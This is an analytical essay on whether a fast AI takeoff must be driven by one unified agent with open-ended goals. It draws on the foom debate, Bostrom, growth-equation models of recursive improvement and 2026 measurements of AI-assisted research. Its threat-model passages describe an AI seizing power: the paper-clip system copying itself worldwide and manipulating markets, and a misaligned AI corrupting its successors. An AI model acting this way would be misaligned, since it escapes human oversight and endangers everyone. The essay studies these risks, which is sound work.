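# Whether a fast AI takeoff must be driven by one unified goal-directed agent

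## The argument from fast progress to a single agent

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems about as capable as people to systems far more capable. Estimates of its length range from days to decades. A *fast takeoff* lasts months or less, which is too quick for governments and other institutions to adjust.

Writers on AI risk have often described a fast takeoff as the work of a single machine that learns to improve itself, becomes more capable than anything else on Earth, and reshapes the world to suit goals that nobody meant to give it. Anyone who accepts this account will see the main danger of fast progress as *misalignment*, in which AI systems pursue ends that their developers and users did not intend.

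The argument claims both that AI progress will be fast and that it will be driven by a single agent, but the first claim doesn't obviously imply the second. The chip industry has improved its products at a remarkable rate for decades, partly by using chips to design chips, and none of its machines has goals for the wider world. AI progress might follow the same pattern, only much faster. The answer affects what people should do now. The urgent work is on the machine's goals if a single machine with its own goals is coming, but if the capability will be spread over many programs that each do a limited job for somebody, the people who assign those jobs become a larger part of the worry.

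A *goal-directed system*, or agent, chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. Even a chess program meets this definition. The machine in the story is alarming because it has an *open-ended goal*, one without limits of time, scope or resources, so that more power always helps. A *bounded task* has such limits, and the work stops when the task ends. A *unified agent* is a system whose parts all serve one open-ended goal over time. A *component* is one model, running copy or program that does part of a larger system's work.

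### Where the picture came from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, but Gizmodo includes it.

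Good's definition covers only the machine's ability, not whether it has goals or what they might be. The designing machine is also separate from the better machines it designs, so the intelligence explosion could pass through a long succession of systems with no continuing self.

The single machine became central to the discussion in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson opened with a thought experiment that involved no artificial mind. People use tools of one kind to improve tools of another kind, and sometimes these improvements form a circle, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. He imagined a company, UberTool Corp, that finds an exceptionally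 good circle and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries.

Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood early what computer tools would look like, but his team displaced almost nobody. Hanson's explanation was that tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who doubts UberTool should believe that a small team of AI minds, "or even a single mind", could do the same.

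Yudkowsky answered that the loop would go deeper with AI than with anything before it. In all of history so far, he argued, whatever did the improving stayed nearly fixed while its products got better. Natural selection built cats, which did not redesign natural selection, and human brains built science but stayed much as they were. An AI able to redesign itself completely would, he thought, have no such fixed part, and beyond some threshold its capability would rise sharply. He wrote that the argument would still hold if the rise took two years rather than a week, though two years is slower than a fast takeoff as defined above. In his default case for where the AI's goals come from, researchers with shallow insight build it, its values drift as it changes itself haphazardly, and those values become fixed once it is clever enough to guarantee that later changes preserve them.

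This is mainly an argument for a fast loop, though it also describes what happens to the values of a mind that runs one. It does not establish that the loop has to run inside one mind. Yudkowsky did say that a self-improving AI would not need to cooperate with large societies of equals that had different goals, but he set that point aside as a separate topic. He and Hanson had also already distinguished the question of whether one competitor would dominate the rest from the question of what that competitor would want. When Hanson used the word "friendliness" in discussing the first question, Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other can be quite friendly, depending on what it values and does.

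*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces Hanson's later sketch of the scenario he rejects. In it, a single AI system and a small supporting team start with tiny resources. They find a big innovation in AI design, which quickly leads to several more. Within days to months, the AI is better at theft or innovation than the rest of the world put together, and it takes over. Hanson compares this to a comic-book plot. He replies, among other things, that brains resemble cities and economies, where overall architecture matters less than a large amount of capable detail. The sketch also begins with the team and its AI making discoveries together but ends with the AI alone owning the world. Better AI design doesn't by itself explain how the team drops out.

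The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is one reason people slip from fast progress to a single agent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) pointed out that if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether it calls the new code "self". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, and he includes cases where people still do almost all the work. *Recursive improvement* is a better term for this broad usage. It means AI advances that speed up further AI advances, whether or not any system modifies itself. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive improvement strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating.

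Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the most influential version of the single-agent picture. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a superintelligent agent could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased. But the book also describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but faster, quality superintelligence thinks better, and collective superintelligence combines many minds. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition of the third form as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Today's companies and scientific communities fall far short of this definition. According to *Superintelligence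 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, a collective superintelligence is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts, and adding members can improve it. A reader could therefore accept nearly all of Bostrom's account of how capable machines might become without concluding that the capability belongs to one mind.

Ordinary usage assumes that a takeoff happens to a single system. A community glossary entry, *AI Takeoff*, defines a takeoff as the process of "an Artificial General Intelligence" going from some threshold, often human level, to being able to control the fate of civilization. Because the article "an" is singular, anyone who adopts this definition has accepted that takeoff happens to one system before hearing a reason for it.

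### The argument in numbered form

Different authors put the pieces together differently. A reconstruction that makes the joints visible has five premises.

1. AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI, and this makes progress fast.
2. The leading capability sits in one system.
3. That system has coherent, open-ended goals.
4. By default those goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and instrumental convergence makes the difference dangerous.
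5. Speed leaves no time to correct the system, and no rival is able to resist it.

The conclusion, called the *dominance claim* here, is that if takeoff is fast, misalignment is a larger source of catastrophic risk than misuse, accident or structural risk.

*Misuse* is deliberate harm by people who use AI, such as a group that has a model help it build a weapon. An *accident* is harm from error or malfunction in which no AI system pursues an unintended end, as when a faulty control program shuts down a power grid. *Structural risk* is harm from the way AI changes the incentives and relations among people and institutions, as when competing companies each cut safety testing because the others have. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They note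 that misuse may begin with a system working as its makers intended. A better-aligned model would not prevent that kind of misuse and might even assist it.

The process described in Premise 1 is now happening, at least in part. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models made as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. How far such a loop can accelerate depends on the equation that governs its growth. The estimate is not evidence about how many agents are involved.

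In premise 3, a system is "coherent" if its preferences are consistent enough for an observer to describe it as maximising the expected value of one utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Some theorists hold that any sufficiently capable system must become coherent in this sense, but the theorems they appeal to are disputed.

*Instrumental convergence*, in premise 4, is the thesis that many different open-ended goals give reasons to seek resources, power and self-preservation. In a standard example, as told in a Fourmilab book review, a paper-clip factory installs a computing system to handle design, manufacturing and distribution. The system becomes superintelligent before any other does. Overnight it copies itself around the world and manipulates financial markets to obtain resources, so that it can maximise the number of paper clips in its future. Money and copies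 of itself would help with almost any goal, so the system pursues them although nobody gave it either as a goal.

The illustration depends heavily on the instruction having no limit. If the instruction had been to make ten thousand clips by Friday from the wire in the warehouse and then stop, most of the reasons for seizing the financial markets would disappear. Some might remain, since the system would still have some reason to keep running until Friday. Sienicki and Sienicki say explicitly that whether resources and continued operation acquire instrumental value for a system depends on the system and the constraints around it. Premise 4 is therefore plausible mostly because of the word "open-ended" in premise 3.

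Ord gives several mechanisms for premise 5. Recursive improvement may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond. It may produce larger jumps from one model to the next, which removes the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. It widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. And it could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Most of this would be just as true of a vast collection of limited programs as of one mind, because the programs could also improve faster than regulators could respond. Only the deliberate corruption of successors requires an AI with aims beyond its present task.

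Even if all five premises hold, they show only that a misaligned system could be catastrophic and that nobody could stop it. The dominance claim also ranks misalignment above misuse, which requires assuming that fast progress raises the danger from misalignment more than the danger from misuse. A group of people with an unbeatable lead and an obedient system would also be dangerous.

### Four things that "one agent" runs together

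Premises 2, 3 and 5 all seem to concern the same single thing, but they may not, because there are at least four things one could count: *developers*, the companies or states that build and run the leading AI; *sets of trained weights*, the numbers that training leaves in a model and that determine how it responds; *running processes*, each a copy of a model at work with its own inputs and memory; and *goals*. In some familiar cases, these four counts differ.

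| Case | Developers | Sets of weights | Running processes | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that builds AI | One | Usually several | Very many | One on paper, many among the staff |
| A chess engine playing a game | One | One | One | One, which ends with the game |
| Thousands of copies of one model on different tasks | One | One | Thousands | One per task, unless training has left a shared goal |

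UberTool Corp shows how little follows from there being only one developer. It is a single firm, but it owns a set of tools. If it took over most industries, the tools would have worked as designed and the owners would have got what they wanted. That would be a catastrophic concentration of power, but under the definitions above it would count as misuse rather than misalignment, even though progress was fast and one firm won.

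A chess engine is a single system by every criterion, but it is not considered dangerous. It fully meets the definition of goal-directed because it chooses moves based on its prediction that they will lead to a win, but its goal does not extend beyond winning the game. Unity and open-endedness are therefore separate properties, so premise 3 needs a defence even if premise 2 is secure.

Copies of an AI system can have different goals even though they share the same weights, because a goal can refer to the particular copy that has it ("my side wins", "my task succeeds"). If two copies of the engine play each other, for example, their goals are opposed, since each can win only if the other loses.

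Thousands of copies of one model are the realistic case, and also the hardest to classify as one agent or many. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, given that AI agents currently run as multiple instances of the same training. One copy might be drafting a contract while another fixes a program and a third runs an experiment on a new model. These copies might be thousands of limited systems that happen to be built alike. Or training might have given every copy the same lasting aim beyond its current task, in which case they amount to one agent running in many places at once. The answer depends on what training puts into the weights and whether the copies act on it together, not on the number of copies.

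Similar behaviour among AI systems is weak evidence that they share a goal. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of them could make the same mistake at the same time without any common purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated where institutions depend on shared models. Such failures could be extremely serious, but they would be accidents under the definitions above. Their remedies, such as using several different models, differ from those for a hidden shared goal.

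The paper-clip machine is the opposite case from the two chess engines. Its copies are all over the world, and they all work toward the same goal. The story therefore requires a single goal but not a single process. It would probably also work without a single set of weights, if the machine built quite different helper programs that served the same goal.

This is a problem for the argument because the usual grounds for premise 2 concern how many competitors end up dominant. Ord's widening gap is between a leading AI system and its rival, so it shows at most that one developer's AI may end up far ahead. Hanson likewise lists conditions that increase the distance between the best competitor and the rest, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices and prior wins that make the next win easier, and conditions that reduce it, such as information leaks and shared standards. Even if every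 condition favoured a runaway winner, that would not establish how many goals are at work inside the winner's data centres. Premises 3 and 5 need a single goal there. If the leading developer's copies have no goal in common, some of them might serve to watch the others, and it becomes doubtful that there is "no rival able to resist", since the rival could be among the copies.

### Which premises are in dispute

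The dispute is over premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is a condition of the dominance claim, which begins with "if takeoff is fast". The mechanism behind the speed still matters, because it might affect whether a fast takeoff favours one system.

Premises 4 and 5 are taken as given for the sake of argument, though both are open to criticism. Hanson's case against a runaway winner is in effect a case against half of premise 5, and Sienicki and Sienicki deny that every capable AI must seek power. But these objections have little to do with the number of agents. It is more interesting to ask why fast progress should produce a system with open-ended goals, even if such goals would probably come out wrong and a fast-moving system with wrong goals would be close to unstoppable. Granting premise 4 leaves this question open, because it means granting only that if a system has open-ended goals, they will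 by default differ from the intended ones in a dangerous way, not that any system has such goals.

Either premise 2 or premise 3 could fail while the other holds, and the risks depend on which one fails. If premise 2 is false and premise 3 is true, there are many powerful agents with open-ended goals of their own. Misalignment is still a danger, but the agents may check one another, collude, or fight with people caught in between. If premise 2 is true and premise 3 is false, one system is the most capable but has no open-ended goals of its own. The danger then depends much more on who gives it instructions.

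Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on advanced technology, describes a picture in which both premises are false. In what he calls *comprehensive AI services*, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, including building new services. *Tool AI* computes and reports answers or plans and leaves the action to people. It mainly casts doubt on premise 3, since even one enormously capable tool would have no project of its own to pursue.

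## What makes AI progress fast

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff is fast if the effort grows steeply, if improvements are easy to find, or both.

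In Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, the effort includes work by the project's staff and the outside world, as well as the system's own contribution. After a point he calls the crossover, the system contributes most of the effort. The ratio would be the same if that effort came from ten thousand separate programs that each did one limited job, because it doesn't depend on what goals the programs have or whether they share them. The crossover therefore need not involve one machine taking charge of its own development, although it sounds that way.

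Nobody has a unit for optimization power or recalcitrance, so Bostrom's ratio of the two can't be used to predict how fast a takeoff would be. Economists have a version whose parts they can at least try to measure.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion borrow an equation that, as Ord explains, the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives technology. In the AI version, A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computer chips can do:

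growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is research labour, and the constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate one another's work and have trouble coordinating. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless more labour makes up for it.

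With human researchers, L grows slowly, so the increasing difficulty of further improvements, measured by β, usually slows progress eventually. If AI systems do the research instead, L equals the available compute multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With compute fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

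Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. For a worked example, then, suppose that the first doubling takes nine months and that β is 0.5.

| λ | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
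|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | About 7% shorter | About 5 years 7 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 7 years 6 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | About 7% longer | About 10 years 5 months |

The first row is an intelligence explosion, but a leisurely one that nobody would call a fast takeoff.

The derivation doesn't refer to goals. L would have the same value whether the work came from one enormous mind, a million copies of a model on separate assignments, or a large human staff with very good tools. Because A measures efficiency rather than intelligence, Ord says the model describes a labour explosion, in which the size of the workforce explodes, rather than an intelligence explosion.

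Unity could still matter indirectly, because a single agent might duplicate less work than a crowd would, which would raise λ. A shared record of failed experiments or a good scheduling program might also raise λ, and neither has goals of its own.

More elaborate models also have no variable for what the AI systems are trying to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues model AI research as a network in which better algorithms raise AI capabilities and better capabilities speed up the search for algorithms. They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself when the combined elasticity around all the loops exceeds 1. In the simple equation, the loops contribute 1−β and λ, so the condition is again that λ is larger than β. Their fuller versions add data, chips for experiments, and the wider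 economy, but still no variable for the systems' goals.

In the simple equation, every improvement takes effect immediately, but in practice someone has to train and deploy the next system first. Ord calls the time each loop takes the *generation time*, and shows that capability can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. This rules out less than it seems to, because hardly anyone expects literal infinity. A loop with a fixed generation time of three months could still produce very large gains within a year.

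### One fast worker or a thousand ordinary ones

The parallel penalty is probably where the intuition for a single mind gets most of its force. With λ at 0.5, a thousand workers together achieve only about 32 times as much as one, since 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. A single worker who thinks a thousand times faster has nobody to trip over and achieves a thousand times as much. Matching that worker with ordinary ones would take a million of them. (This is generous to the fast thinker, because an experiment that takes a week still takes a week however quickly the researcher thinks.)

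By this arithmetic, thinking faster helps far more than adding workers. But fast serial work doesn't require a single unified agent. One program could spend an afternoon thinking a thousand times faster than a person about why a training run crashed, report the cause, and stop. Another could pick up the report and spend the next afternoon on the repair. The steps of the research have to happen in order, but a different worker can do each one without caring about anything beyond it. Handing over notes loses some information, which would slow down a relay of short-lived workers. How much it would slow them down is an empirical question, since λ and β don't measure this delay.

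### Estimates of the returns to research

The feedback loop accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. The most prominent recent attempt to determine whether it does is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe the loop entirely in terms of a growing research workforce.

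Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of the returns between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They say that the data are limited and the modelling assumptions simplified.

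The first row of the table above also has returns of 1.2, but there a tenfold rise in pace takes about ten years. The ratio determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly that happens also depends on the pace of progress when full automation arrives and on the gap between λ and β, which can be wide or narrow for the same ratio. In an October 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam focuses on the assumption about λ, which he thinks matters most. By his account, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. In Jones's original equation λ can't exceed 1, because additional researchers get in each other's way, whereas at 1.4 they would make each other more productive. Naam thinks the evidence on teams of AI agents strongly suggests the opposite.

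A takeoff could, however, be fast without any sustained acceleration. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. In the pessimistic third row of the table, where λ is 0.4, a sudden thousandfold increase in research labour would raise the pace by a factor of about 16. The ten doublings that would have taken more than ten years would then take about eight months, even though each would be slower than the last. That would be a fast takeoff without an intelligence explosion. This calculation assumes that the extra labour arrives all at once and that research needs only labour. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the result shows how much a larger workforce alone could speed up research.

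Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard equation treats a large enough group of weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore divides progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of work each unit of compute yields on those tasks.

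An intelligence explosion then needs AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly, because the slower of the two limits the pace. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for some tasks, but the tasks humans still do hold back overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but a fixed stock of chips must be divided among them.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. The efficiency figures come from earlier studies. Returns above 1 support acceleration, and the central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95% intervals are very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either condition could fail. When Tadepalli repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs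 at random, 49% of the draws produce an explosion, which is almost uninformative. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of draws seems more useful. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The structure of Tadepalli's model is more relevant to the single-agent argument than its odds are. In it, the human share of AI research tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate without limit. An intelligence explosion in this model requires a growing list of tasks that AI can do, but no single system has to be able to do a researcher's whole job. Drexler's account of automated research also starts from such a list.

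Chan and colleagues regard an explosion as dangerous. They worry that capabilities would grow faster than society could adapt, that people would lose oversight and control of AI systems, and that whoever holds the best systems could escape the checks that normally limit power. Misaligned AI is central to only the second concern.

### Compute as a limit

Researchers usually test an idea by training a model, which takes chips. If AI adds researchers but not chips, many ideas may go untested. How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. A careful researcher can learn more from ten experiments than a careless one learns from fifty, but perhaps nobody can do without experiments.

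Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined chips and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, additional thinking can make up for scarce compute, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, scarce compute caps research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

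Their first estimate was 2.58, well within the range that favors an explosion. They then allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow along with the largest models, in which case the relevant quantity is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. This lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

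The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the study has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

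The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues find evidence for both views. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better research might improve the extrapolations, but small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow. Training data is also a problem, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for the shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

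A single unified agent would face these limits just as many separate systems would. It might make more progress with the same chips if it chose better experiments, but that advantage would come from good judgement, which a narrow AI system that advises on experimental design could also provide.

### What more agents add

In his October essay, Naam considers whether large numbers of AI agents can solve problems that small numbers can't. He accepts that more agents get through many separate problems faster, but argues that the gains shrink very quickly on harder problems. The clearest evidence from larger teams, he says, shows returns that are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 to 1,000 agents adds only as much as going from 10 to 100.

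If research output rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of agents, the feedback loop would weaken severely. The effective value of λ would fall as the workforce grew, to about 0.14 at a thousand agents and 0.07 at a million. For progress to keep accelerating, the difficulty of finding new ideas would have to rise extremely slowly. Naam concedes that he has less experimental data than he would like and that new ways of dividing up problems could change this conclusion.

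One objection is that swarms of AI agents have already solved very hard problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Around 10,000 agents worked on it concurrently for 88 hours. If extra agents add so little, it is surprising that such a large group solved a problem that generations of mathematicians could not.

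Naam answers that we know how many agents were running, but someone still has to measure what the additional ones contributed. This is fair, because without a run of the same model with 100 agents, nobody can tell whether the other 9,900 were essential or the model had simply become good enough. The example is still relevant, because a proof needs only one success and a computer can often check it, so a wide search is useful even if nearly every attempt fails. Some AI research is similar. For example, a change that makes training cheaper is fairly easy to recognise once found. It is unclear how much of the remaining progress depends on new concepts, which are harder to recognise and perhaps harder to search for.

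The swarm is also a good example of many workers pursuing a bounded task, since the agents had a single theorem to prove and could finish.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that the gains from parallel work will be limited. Liang treats a project as a long series of decisions. An AI agent can guess what the person in charge would want on routine decisions, but the person has to make the novel ones. The argument follows Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If a tenth of a job must happen in sequence, adding processors can't make the whole job more than ten times faster, because the sequential tenth still takes just as long. Liang thinks that new insights must also happen in sequence, because each one depends on the last. On this view, AI could compress a century of biology into five or ten years, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei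 has suggested, but not into five or ten months.

Liang doesn't claim to have proved this. The central result, that human effort grows in step with the size of the project, is largely built into the assumptions, and the simulations only work out what those assumptions imply. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because AI systems learn during a task, so fewer and fewer decisions are novel as the work goes on. Even if insights do come in sequence, an AI could speed up the sequence without any parallel work by having each insight in an hour instead of a month.

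Liang's model is also the one place in this literature where agency might affect the speed. The slow part is a person who has to supply the intent. An AI that formed its own intentions and pursued its own goals wouldn't have to wait, so the fastest progress might come from something like an agent, though Liang sets that case aside as outside the model. But removing the delay doesn't require an AI with an open-ended goal. The AI has to make good decisions in the middle of a research project, such as which result to believe or which experiment to run next, and it can do so while working on an assignment that somebody else chose and that ends when a new model is trained. A developer who keeps lengthening the assignments might still gradually end up giving the AI an open-ended goal.

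### The loop in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how much AI progress will accelerate as AI automates AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small, and probably unrepresentative because most of the 182 people invited did not take part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR has since measured a marked acceleration at one company.

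That measurement, the basis for Salvaggio's figure of two years' progress in one, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

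The result depends on the method of analysis and the choice of index. Lorica reports that different ways of treating the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than the public index it is based on, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Coding is more relevant to the loop, but an index full of easily checked tasks may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks.

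METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, but that there are signs its fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In informal polls, employees put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. According to Naam, OpenAI had a similar gap, using 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher but running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.

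Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster too. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about possible obstacles several times and have little confidence in this conclusion. Still, the speed-up was larger than some informed people had expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.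 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Better assistants could double the pace of research without causing an intelligence explosion, if the pace then stayed at that level. Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on what would happen if chips and staff stopped growing, and at Anthropic both kept growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but did not show that growth had stopped.

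In September 2026, seven weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop must be to sustain itself. They measured AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index on which Anthropic's is based, and calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, so the loop was too weak, though getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on the kind of reported gains that METR distrusts. In a separate essay that month, Naam concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By both estimates the loop can't yet sustain itself, but they differ widely on how much stronger it must get. If Cunningham and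 colleagues are right, a few generations of better models might be enough, while Naam thinks it would probably take a conceptual breakthrough.

Even a loop that sustained itself might not improve AI at every kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that make AI research more efficient, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A loop could improve the narrow capabilities much faster than the broad ones. The leading systems would then be far better than today's at redesigning training software, but not much better at running a business or negotiating a treaty.

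## Fast progress through services and tools

The equations for AI research allow for a fast takeoff in which no AI system has aims of its own, but they don't describe how such a takeoff would work. Karnofsky and Drexler tried to describe how very capable AI could work without such aims, and Drexler applied his account directly to fast progress.

### A tool that reports to a person

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He reviewed the institute, where Yudkowsky worked on making superintelligent agents safe, after people kept asking about it. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

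Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps. It compares several routes, scores each one for things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, yet he sees no reason to expect trickery from it, because it has no goal of getting him to take the route.

According to Karnofsky, tools and agents differ in their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. The two could therefore share nearly all their code and be equally intelligent. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what comes after it, which Karnofsky thinks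 is possible with most or all modern software. IBM's Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

People had told Karnofsky that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably become an agent. He doubted both claims. A developer could improve a tool for a set number of rounds, or until it reached a set level of ability, and then stop with a new tool. He also expected that any software able to improve itself this way would already be very useful as a tool. Others told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that this would call for security measures against reckless developers, who were unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe goals.

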